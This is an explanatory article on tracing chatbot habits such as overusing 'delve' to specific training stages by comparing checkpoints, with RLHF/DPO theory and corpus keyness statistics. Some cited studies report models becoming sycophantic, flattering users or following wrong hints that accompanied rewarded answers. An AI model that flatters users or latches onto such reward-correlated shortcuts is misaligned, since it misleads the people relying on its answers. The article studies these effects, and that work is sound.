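# Tracing Model Behaviours to Training Stages by Comparing Outputs Before and After Tuning

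## What does it mean to compare a model before and after tuning?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for everything that could come next. Developers turn it into a chatbot through several rounds of training, each with different data and a different goal, and some publish a copy of the model after every round. Researchers can run the same prompts through two of these copies, compare the answers statistically, and attribute the differences to the training between them. They use this comparison to trace a chatbot's habits, such as overusing a word, to one part of its training.

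The method became known through research into why ChatGPT overuses certain words. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific abstracts, and ChatGPT used them much more often than human authors did. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) considered several possible causes, including the initial training text, the sample dialogues used in later training, the architecture, the choice of algorithms, something peculiar to scientific prompts, and human evaluators' ratings of answers. They could not get the measurements they needed from any version of ChatGPT, so they used Meta's Llama 2, which is available in versions from before and after chat training. ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable than human ones for the version with chat training, but there was almost no difference for the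 version without it. Since the two versions share an architecture, this suggested that chat training was responsible. But that training included both sample dialogues and human ratings, and the test could not separate their effects.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of about 3.9 trillion tokens for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with over 95% of them from web pages. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives an example of a base model that receives an instruction and continues writing it instead of following it.

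Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Tülu 3, Ai2's recipe for tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), used about 939,000 prompts for SFT, including real users' requests, maths and coding problems, and requests a chatbot should refuse.

Preference tuning comes next and uses judgements about which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to a prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

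Preference data often involves no human choices. For the Think version of OLMo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, paired answers from two Qwen 3 models, one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 0.6 billion. They treated the larger model's answer as the better one in each pair, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers. If tuning on such pairs makes a word more common, the cause may be a difference between the two Qwen models rather than anyone's taste.

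The last stage in these pipelines is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as solving a maths problem or writing exactly three paragraphs, and rewards it for each correct answer.

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and the main versions of OLMo 3 go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Other models skip some of these stages. Ettinger and colleagues note that the developers of OpenThoughts3 used only SFT, and those of SmolLM used only SFT and DPO. The instruct model is the assistant that a developer releases at the end, whichever stages it went through.

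### The comparison, step by step

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Each checkpoint has an output distribution, meaning the probability it gives to every possible answer to a prompt. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an answer y, and π for the model. The probability of the whole answer is a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

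Training changes π, so comparing two checkpoints in principle means comparing two such distributions. Neither can be written out in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion possible answers of just two tokens. Researchers therefore draw answers from each checkpoint and work with the resulting collection, called the sampled corpus. This corpus only estimates the distribution, and a second draw from the same checkpoint would give slightly different counts.

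Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, followed a procedure that shows the usual steps well:

1. Choose two checkpoints. They took the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.
2. Give both the same prompts. Theirs were the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, a date before chatbots were in common use, with a request to continue the text.
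3. Collect the answers. After GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had removed repetition loops and remarks such as "Certainly, here is ...", they had 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the instruct model.
4. Count a feature. They counted lemmas, the dictionary forms that group "delve" with "delves". The verb "underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the instruct model's.
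5. Test the difference. A chi-square test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both checkpoints really used the lemma at the same rate.
6. Attribute the difference to whatever happened between the two checkpoints.

Step 4 can use any feature that a program or a reader can count, such as a sentence pattern, a British spelling or a refusal. The first five steps are measurement, which a researcher can improve with more text and better statistics. Step 6 is an inference, and how much it can establish depends almost entirely on which two checkpoints the researcher chose at step 1. If they are too far apart, more text won't make up for it.

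### Why a base–instruct pair cannot isolate preference tuning

Researchers most often compare a base model with the instruct model made from it, since many developers of open models release just those two. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), a study of how much chatbots repeat the previous speaker's sentence structures, used eight such pairs. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also compared base models with tuned ones.

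Suppose the pipeline has three tuning stages, and let each name below stand for the rate of some word in the text from that checkpoint. Then

instruct − base = (SFT − base) + (DPO − SFT) + (instruct − DPO)

where the last bracket is the contribution of RLVR. A base–instruct pair supplies the left-hand side only. The terms on the right can have any sizes, and they can have opposite signs. Take an invented word that occurs 10 times per million words in the base model's text, 60 times after SFT, 45 times after DPO and 50 times after RLVR. The pair shows a fivefold rise, and a researcher who credited it to preference tuning would have the direction wrong, because in this example DPO made the word rarer.

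Juzek and Ward concede in the 2025 study that their two Llama models also differ in instruction tuning, training for the use of software tools, and safety work. They argue that learning from human feedback is the most plausible source of the over-used words because none of these other differences is known to cause over-use. This premise is weak. The lack of a known effect of supervised fine-tuning on vocabulary means little if few people have measured it separately, and their own list of possible causes from the year before included the fine-tuning data. To their credit, they also tested whether human raters prefer text that contains the flagged words. This is a different kind of evidence, and the argument about preferences has to rest mostly on it.

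A more elaborate statistic on the same pair of models still cannot separate the effects of SFT and DPO. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) introduces a score for the share of a word's over-use that preference tuning explains. A word scores high if the instruct model uses it more than both human authors and the base model do, with a deduction for any over-use already present in the base model. The deduction helps by removing habits that date from pretraining. But the calculation has no term for SFT, so a word made common by SFT would score just as high as one made common by DPO. The paper's conclusion uses the safer phrase "instruction/preference stage". One of its six model families was OLMo 2, for which a separate SFT checkpoint was available.

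A smaller complication is that base models have often already seen assistant-like text. The late pretraining mix for OLMo 2 includes a 17-billion-token source of instruction data, and Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and reasoning traces to the corresponding phase of OLMo 3 to prepare the model for tuning. These are still base models, because they were trained to predict the next token. But some of the effect of instruction data on a model's prose may already be present before tuning, and the comparison won't show that part.

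### Checkpoint series

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints in a series can show which training stage changed a behaviour. A checkpoint series is the set of checkpoints that one developer releases from successive stages of the same pipeline, and in a complete series only one stage separates each checkpoint from the next. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed models and base–instruct pairs cannot show which stage makes chatbots answer every dialect in Standard English. The paper follows ten series from Tülu 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and 3, and Zephyr, a tuned version of the Mistral model. In the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the tendency to copy a user's British spelling fell at SFT and again by a similar amount at DPO, which a base–instruct pair would have shown as a single drop.

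Ai2's releases provide the most material for these comparisons. Tülu 3 has separate SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. OLMo 2 comes with its training data, thousands of intermediate checkpoints and checkpoints from the tuning stages. For OLMo 3, Ai2 released the data and checkpoints from every stage of several parallel training lines. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 13 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line (which answers directly), and six trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

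Usable series exist outside Ai2 too. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, used a base, an SFT and a later-stage checkpoint from each of seven pipelines, 21 checkpoints in all. The pipelines include those of SmolLM2 and the Chinese model InternLM2.

Comparing checkpoints requires knowing which model each one was trained from, and their names can mislead. The SFT checkpoint in OLMo 3's Instruct line was trained from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, so a comparison of base with Instruct-SFT spans two rounds of SFT on very different data. InternLM2's developers released two pretrained models, one of which had additional pretraining, and the SFT checkpoint descends from the other one. Comparing it with the wrong pretrained model would attribute differences to SFT that come from pretraining. Some series also leave out the base model.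 Kou and colleagues began their Tülu series at SFT because access to the base models was restricted.

Closed developers generally don't release their base models or the stages between base and final model. Some downloadable models, such as Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, also have no released base model. Juzek and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their study partly because OpenAI has offered no public base variant since GPT-4. Outsiders therefore cannot run the comparison on ChatGPT, the chatbot whose frequent use of "delve" started the discussion. Findings from OLMo or Llama apply to ChatGPT only to the extent that the training was similar, and OpenAI has not published enough to determine how similar it was.

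### Three questions

Two checkpoints and a shared set of prompts are enough to tell whether the outputs changed, and a base–instruct pair works well for this. The remaining concerns are about measurement, namely whether the counts are reliable and whether the two models faced the same task.

**At which stage did they change?** Answering this takes a series of checkpoints from successive stages. Even then, "the effect of DPO" means its effect on the particular SFT checkpoint it started from. The data may depend on that checkpoint too. In Tülu 3, for example, part of the preference data came from comparing the SFT model's own answers with those of other models. The same stage can also raise or lower a score depending on the starting checkpoint. When Ettinger and colleagues applied RLVR to the 7-billion-parameter Think model straight after SFT, its score on a coding benchmark rose by 2.9 points,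 but when they applied it after DPO, the score fell by 1.7 points. These were single runs, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but they are a reason not to assume that a stage has the same effect on every model.

Comparing checkpoints from before and after a stage shows only that a change happened during that stage, not which part of the stage caused it. Each stage combines an algorithm, a dataset, a starting checkpoint and many settings. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO removed much more variety from the answers in OLMo 3's Instruct line than in its Think line, although the method was the same. This could be because the preference data differed, or because SFT had already removed most of the variety from the Think line before DPO began. Released checkpoints alone cannot separate these two explanations.

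To separate them, a researcher has to train again with one ingredient changed. Ettinger and colleagues did this by starting two runs from the same SFT checkpoint. Further SFT on the better answers from their preference pairs lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. Both runs used the same better answers, so those answers alone cannot explain the gain. It must come from the contrast with the worse answers and the training method that uses that contrast. A researcher could compare word counts between two such runs instead of benchmark scores, provided the developer has released the training data along with the checkpoints.

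## What does preference tuning do to the output distribution in theory?

RLHF and DPO share an idealised solution, in which each answer's probability after tuning equals its probability before tuning multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. If real training came close to this solution, comparing the checkpoints before and after tuning would show which answers the training had rewarded.

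### The objective and its optimum

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training raises the average score but also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the checkpoint that the stage started from. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference, the quantity to maximise for each prompt is

E_π[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

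The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The developer sets β, the amount subtracted from the average reward for each unit of divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, build on a known result about the best possible π:

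π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

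Only the second term depends on π, and it is optimal when π equals π*. Maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to matching the target distribution π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that the method works because of this matching rather than the pursuit of reward.

The formula only multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. In theory, preference tuning reweights answers the model could already give and adds no new ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, found something similar inside networks when they tracked repetition and flattery of the user through training. SFT substantially changed the internal structures linked to these behaviours, while reward-based training mostly changed how often and how strongly the model used the existing ones.

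Suppose a type of answer has probability 0.01 under the reference model and a reward advantage of about 2.3β over all other answers, which multiplies its odds by 10. Its odds rise from 1/99 to 10/99, so its probability rises to 10/109, or about 0.092. With the same advantage, a type that started at 0.5 would rise to about 0.91. The first becomes about nine times as common and the second less than twice as common, so ranking features by their relative increase in frequency doesn't rank them by reward.

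The rearranged formula, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, also shows how to recover the reward. The log ratio of tuned to reference probability gives it up to a constant, β log Z(x), which is the same for every answer to one prompt and drops out when we compare two of them. DPO relies on this. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Rafailov and colleagues replaced each reward with β times the log ratio, and Z cancelled. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

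−log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Here y₁ is the answer marked as better. Training on this loss raises its log ratio relative to that of the worse answer.

### From rewards to word counts

A corpus study doesn't observe rewards. It counts some feature f(x, y) of the answers, such as the number of times "underscore" occurs, and compares the averages. Write w(x, y) for the factor exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). The tuned average of f is the reference average of f × w, and w itself averages exactly 1 over the reference model's answers. So

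tuned mean of f − reference mean of f = mean of (f × w) − (mean of f) × (mean of w) = Cov(f, w)

with every mean on the right taken over the reference model's answers to one prompt. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have higher weights. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this identity and use it to work out when tuning makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. If β is large, so that tuning is gentle, the covariance is roughly Cov(f, r)/β, and the feature rises whenever answers that contain more of it have higher rewards on average.

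The identity does not require the reward to depend on f. Suppose a reward model gives formal answers higher scores, regardless of the individual words they contain. Suppose also that half of the reference model's answers are formal, and that "underscore" occurs in 4% of formal answers and 1% of the others, or 2.5% overall. If tuning raises the share of formal answers to 80%, the word will occur in 3.4% of answers, an increase of more than a third that happens only because the word is more common in formal answers.

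A word's frequency can rise only so far in this way. Dividing the two means instead of subtracting them shows that a word's fold change equals the average weight w over its occurrences in the reference model's text. Since w averages 1 over all answers, a property that half of them already have can at most double in frequency, and so can a word that merely accompanies it. In Juzek and Ward's counts, the verb "underscore" was 29 times as common in the instruct version of Llama 3.2 as in the base version. If preference tuning caused that entire increase, the word must have either accompanied something both rare and strongly rewarded or been rewarded itself.

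Corpus studies usually report rates per million words. Such a rate is the average count per answer divided by the average answer length, and tuning can change both. If answers become twice as long and contain "however" twice as many times, the rate stays the same.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, compared the effect of rewarding a feature directly with the effect of its occurring alongside rewarded features. They trained eight altered versions of a reward model, which gave more or less credit for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training a small Qwen 3 model against each version, they sampled its current answers and made two forecasts of how they would change. The first used the covariance between a feature and the change in score. The second combined each feature's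 deletion effect, which is the drop in score when only that feature is removed, with how the features occur together. Both forecasts got the direction of the changes right after 200 training steps, but the first explained 82% of the variation in their size and the second 50%. This gap came mostly from length, which had no deletion effect of its own.

This is good evidence that features can become more common without being directly rewarded, though the test was favourable. The researchers fitted a scaling coefficient for each feature and left out two of the eight versions because answers kept hitting the length limit. Anyone with access to the reward model can apply the same idea to a suspect word by scoring the same answers with and without it. If the scores hardly differ, the word probably became more common because of what it accompanies.

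The covariance identity cannot show that preference tuning caused a change in outputs, because it holds for any training step, including SFT. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it in this general form, where w is the ratio of new to old probability and the identity is true by definition. Biologists know it as the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads under natural selection. RLHF theory adds that w should equal exp(r/β)/Z.

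Their experiment shows how strongly training can reinforce a behaviour that accompanies correct answers. They rewarded a small Qwen model for correctly answering four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. This didn't happen when the hints were right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, or 10% of the time. The model was rewarded for correct answers in every case, but following hints accompanied correct answers only when the hints were good.

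### Targets with a single mode

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make the target distribution itself narrow, so that even perfect training would lose variety. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

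If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the target distribution makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. The target then has a single mode that holds nearly all the probability. At β = 0.05, the setting that Lambert gives for the open-instruct training code, the factor is e², about 7.4, so both answers keep a substantial share of the probability. Whether the target has a single mode therefore depends on β and on the scale of the rewards.

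In RLVR, rewards are usually equal across correct answers. The exponential factor is then 1 at any β, so the correct answers keep the proportions they had under the reference model. If the reference model wrote one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so will the tuned model. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure because they use a demanding standard, calling a target multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. In this case, perfect training would preserve the variety among correct answers without adding to it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) similarly points out that answers can become less varied overall because the wrong ones disappear, without any narrowing among the correct ones.

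Other researchers attribute the effect to the optimisation. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points to the direction of the divergence as the cause, since minimising KL(π ‖ π*) tends to fit one peak of the target and neglect the others. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that this happens only when a model is too inflexible to match the target, and that a flexible one can cover every peak. Language models, though very flexible, may not be flexible enough to do this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the network cannot represent the target, a small β will push it towards very few answers.

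A large change in word counts after tuning need not mean a strong preference. With a small β, a tiny difference in reward is enough to turn a habit found in some answers into one found in nearly all of them.

### Where training departs from the formula

The formula compares the tuned model with its reference, which for preference tuning is normally the SFT checkpoint, as Rafailov and colleagues state. The log ratio between an instruct model and its base model also includes the effect of SFT, which doesn't use a reward. Anyone who read the whole ratio as a reward would mistake habits the model learned from the example answers for the preferences of judges.

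Training also stops short of the optimum. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied β, the early changes in the model's answers did not depend on β, and the later changes levelled off at about half the size the formula implies. Using a developer's published β to convert log ratios into rewards would therefore underestimate the rewards, although their order may still be right.

Some RL stages have no KL penalty, so β is zero and the formula does not apply. Karouzos and colleagues note this for the RLVR stage of OLMo 3, and Lambert gives GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models as further examples. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the outputs varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers, training eventually puts all the probability on one answer.

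The wording of a model's reasoning can also change for reasons unrelated to reward. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that if only the final answer earns reward, the text before it can drift arbitrarily far from human language without reducing the reward. They also found that separate runs from the same model on the same data drifted in different ways. A word that becomes more frequent during RLVR may therefore have done so by chance in that run.

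DPO can move probability to answers that nobody preferred. Its loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios. If the better answer's log ratio falls by 1 and the worse answer's falls by 3, the gap widens and the loss improves, even though the better answer is only 37% as likely as before. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may not appear in the preference data. Karouzos and colleagues refer to this effect as likelihood displacement. Because of it, a word can become more common after DPO without being more common in the preferred answers.

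### Measuring probabilities directly

A researcher who has both checkpoints can compute log ratios instead of estimating changes from counts. They run the same prompt and answer through both models, record the log-probability of each token under each model, and subtract. Summing the differences over all the tokens gives the log ratio of the whole answer.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of a base model with its tuned version. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answered 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. That token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words of style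 and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the view that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant.

The two models' answers would differ more than the percentages suggest. The base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written, so it never had to start an assistant's answer by itself. Writing on its own, it would have departed from the chat model's answer at the first token where their choices differed, which at a rate of 22.3% would usually happen within a few tokens. Ranks also don't show changes in probability, since a token can be the first choice of both models with a probability of 0.4 in one and 0.99 in the other.

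The comparison, like Juzek and Ward's test on Llama 2, mixed the effects of SFT and RLHF. But Lin and colleagues also examined two models tuned with SFT alone, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, and found similar words among the exceptions, so SFT can evidently produce much of this style without preference tuning.

Log-probabilities are most useful for rare words. A word that occurs four times per million words will hardly appear in a small sample, but both models assign it a probability in any sentence where it would fit. The log ratio for a given text also has no sampling error. However, the method requires the probabilities from both models, which developers of closed models rarely provide in full. The researcher also has to choose the texts, and this choice matters because a word may become much more likely in a sentence that the tuned model almost never writes.

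Counting words requires only the output text, and it captures what a user would read, including the combined effect of small per-token differences. If each token's log-probability changes by 0.05 in the same direction, the probability of a 200-token answer changes by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But counts are noisy for rare words and depend on the decoding settings.

One can combine the two methods by drawing answers only from the earlier checkpoint and weighting each by its probability ratio (later over earlier) to estimate the later checkpoint's average. Soubki and colleagues did this between successive training updates, and in the hint experiment their estimates came within 0.033 of the directly measured change. The combined method works less well for checkpoints a whole stage apart, because a few answers with very large ratios can dominate the average.

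## How is the over-use of a word measured?

Studies of tuned models measure over-use with statistics borrowed from corpus linguistics. Keyness is how typical a word is of one collection of texts, the target corpus, compared with another, the reference corpus. Mike Scott introduced keyword analysis in 1997, and linguists use it for tasks such as choosing vocabulary for students of a particular subject. In a study of tuning, the later checkpoint's answers are the target and the earlier checkpoint's answers are the reference, so "over-use" means use above the earlier checkpoint's rate, which may be higher or lower than the human rate.

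There are dozens of keyness measures, and they can rank the same words very differently. Sönning (2023), in *Evaluation of keyness metrics*, illustrates them with an invented word and two corpora of ten texts each. Every text has 2,000 words, and the word occurs this many times in each:

- Target: 0, 0, 4, 6, 6, 10, 18, 20, 30, 36 (130 in total)
- Reference: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 6, 10 (22 in total)

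### Chi-square and log-likelihood

The most common measures ignore the division into texts and use only the totals, which fit into a table of four counts:

| | Target | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| The word | 130 | 22 |
| All other words | 19,870 | 19,978 |

The two corpora are equally large. If they used the word at the same rate, we would expect 76 of its 152 occurrences in each, along with 19,924 other words. Chi-square squares the gap between each observed count O and its expected count E, divides by E and adds up the results:

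χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 54²/76 + 54²/76 + 54²/19,924 + 54²/19,924 ≈ 77.0

If the rates were equal and every word were an independent draw, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time.

Dunning (1993) showed in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* that chi-square is very inaccurate for rare words. The test approximates the distribution of counts with a bell curve, which fits poorly when the expected count is below about five. If we expect a word 0.01 times in a 100-word text, the chance of finding it at least once is about 1%, but the bell curve puts it at about 3 × 10⁻²³, so a single occurrence looks almost impossible. When Dunning used chi-square to find associated word pairs in a bank's market reports, many of the top-ranked pairs occurred only once, including one with a misspelling.

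Dunning proposed the log-likelihood statistic, G², instead. It compares how probable the counts are if each corpus has its own rate with how probable they are if both share one rate. For a table of four counts it comes to

G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O/E)

which here is

2 × [130 ln(130/76) + 22 ln(22/76) + 19,870 ln(19,870/19,924) + 19,978 ln(19,978/19,924)] ≈ 85.3

The threshold of 3.84 also applies to G². Halving G² and raising e to that power gives a number that is easier to interpret. Here, it means the counts are about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as probable under separate rates as under a shared rate. G² became the standard choice, and about 80% of the 47 keyness studies that Sönning surveyed used it.

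Both statistics measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. With ten times as many texts and the same rates, G² would be 853, though the word would be no more over-used. This is a bigger problem with language models than with newspapers or novels, because a researcher can keep sampling answers as long as the budget allows. If the two checkpoints' rates differ at all, sampling more text will increase G² without limit. The same amount of text also provides more evidence about common words than about rare ones. Evert notes in *Measuring Keyness* that this is why lists ranked by chi-square or G² often include function words, such as "the" and "of".

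### Ratios and differences

The word occurs 6.5 times per thousand words in the target and 1.1 times in the reference. The rate ratio is 6.5/1.1, so the word is 5.9 times as frequent in the target. Many linguists report the ratio's base-2 logarithm, which is 2.56 here. Each unit is a doubling of the ratio, and words that became rarer get negative values on the same scale. Taking the logarithm doesn't change how the words rank. The rate difference is 6.5 − 1.1, or 5.4 occurrences per thousand words.

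Ratios give more weight to rare words, and differences give more weight to common ones. In Juzek and Ward's counts, "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million words, a ratio of 29 but a difference of about 121 per million. If "the" had risen from 50,000 to 51,000 per million in the same texts, its ratio would be 1.02, but its difference would be 1,000 per million, about eight times that of "underscore".

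Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, ran into both problems when they looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. When they ranked words by difference, "to" and "and" were among the most Democratic and "the" and "of" among the most Republican. When they used ratios, the odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense, but the figure for "April" was even higher, at 7.4. Chance explains much of this. Random variation is largest in absolute terms for common words and in relative terms for rare ones, so ranking by difference favours common words and ranking by ratio favours rare ones.

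The usual quick fixes are to delete function words or to require a minimum number of occurrences. Monroe and colleagues point out that a standard list of function words would have removed "her", a word with obvious political content in a debate on abortion. With a minimum of, say, ten occurrences, the highest-ranked words are mostly those that occur just over ten times.

### Words that one corpus lacks

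If a word never occurs in the reference corpus, its rate ratio is infinite. This is common in tuning studies, since a tuned model may use words that are missing from the base model's sample. Leaving these words out could lose the clearest cases of over-use, but keeping them with infinite ratios would put them all at the top of the list, even those that occurred only once.

Smoothing means adding a small amount to the counts so that none is zero. The amount matters a lot for rare words. Suppose a second invented word occurs three times in Sönning's target corpus and never in the reference. Adding 0.5 to both counts gives a ratio of 3.5/0.5, or 7, which ranks this word above the main example, while adding 1 gives 4/1, or 4, which ranks it below. The main example's ratio falls only from 5.9 to 5.8 or 5.7. A study that ranks words by ratio should therefore state what it added. Another common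 practice is to replace only the zeros with 0.5, but Evert objects that this has no mathematical justification.

A researcher who has both checkpoints can avoid guessing at a constant by comparing the word's log-probabilities instead.

### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues recommend smoothing each word by an amount that depends on how common the word usually is. In effect, one mixes the same imaginary text, with ordinary word frequencies, into both corpora. Statisticians call this an informative Dirichlet prior, after the probability distribution that describes it. Let the imaginary text have α₀ tokens, of which α are the word in question. With y for the word's count in a corpus and n for the size of that corpus, the smoothed log-odds are

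L = ln[(y + α) / (n + α₀ − y − α)]

and δ is L for the target minus L for the reference. Dividing δ by an estimate of its standard error gives a score that takes chance into account:

z = δ / √[1/(y_target + α) + 1/(y_reference + α)]

Suppose the imaginary text has 10,000 tokens and contains the main example word at its average rate over both corpora, 3.8 per thousand, so α = 38. Adding α to each count gives 168 and 60. The odds ratio falls from 5.9 to 2.8, which makes δ about 1.03, and z is 6.9. For the word with counts of three and zero, α is 0.75 and the smoothed odds ratio is 5.0, still larger than the main example's, but z is only 1.3 because so few occurrences leave the word's odds very uncertain. Ranking by z therefore sensibly places the main example above the rarer word, while ranking by δ would reverse them.

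In the Senate speeches, this prior removed "the", "you" and "not" from the Republicans' top twenty words and added "infant", "brutal" and forms of "alive". A larger imaginary text pulls all the scores closer to zero, so its size is another choice researchers have to report.

### Why pooled counts exaggerate the evidence

Chi-square, G² and z all assume that each token is drawn independently. In real texts, however, a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, because the text's topic or style favours it. Dunning acknowledged this but argued that the dependence between words fades quickly with distance.

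If tokens in Sönning's data were independent, the variance of the counts from text to text would be about equal to their mean, which is 13 in the target corpus and 2.2 in the reference corpus. The actual variances are 158 and 11. Under independence, the gap of 108 occurrences between the corpora is 8.8 standard errors, which when squared gives the chi-square value of about 77. If we estimate the standard error from the variation between texts, the gap is only 2.6 standard errors. The difference is still probably real, but the evidence is far weaker than the chi-square value implies.

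*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme case. In the British National Corpus, the name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in fiction by men and 169 times in fiction by women. Chi-square and G² tests of this difference both gave p-values below 0.0001. But the name occurs in only 5 of the 409 texts, and all 408 of the men's instances are in one text, presumably with a character called Matilda. Tests that compared whole texts gave p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

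A stricter threshold for G² doesn't solve the problem, since the exaggeration ranges from small for evenly spread words to enormous for words like "Matilda". *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) proposes shuffling whole documents instead. The test computes G², or any other keyness score, then repeatedly reassigns the documents at random to the two corpora and recomputes the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a score at least as extreme as the real one. A word concentrated in one document will often get a high score in the shuffled data too, so its real score isn't unusual.

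For a language model, the natural unit of analysis is one answer. If a researcher draws several answers to each prompt, the unit should be the prompt. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and tend to share words, so a thousand answers to ten prompts are much closer to ten independent texts than to a thousand.

### Comparing texts instead of tokens

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test ranks all 20 texts by the rate at which each uses the word, then checks whether the target texts rank higher than expected by chance. Only the order of the texts matters, so a text with 36 occurrences would have the same influence with 100 if its rank stayed the same.

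The test's companion measure of effect size is the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen target text uses the word at a higher rate than a randomly chosen reference text, with ties counting as half. Ten target and ten reference texts make 100 pairs. The target text has the higher rate in 73 of them, the rates are equal in 13, and the reference text has the higher rate in 14. The probability of superiority is (73 + 6.5)/100, or about .80, where .50 would mean no difference.

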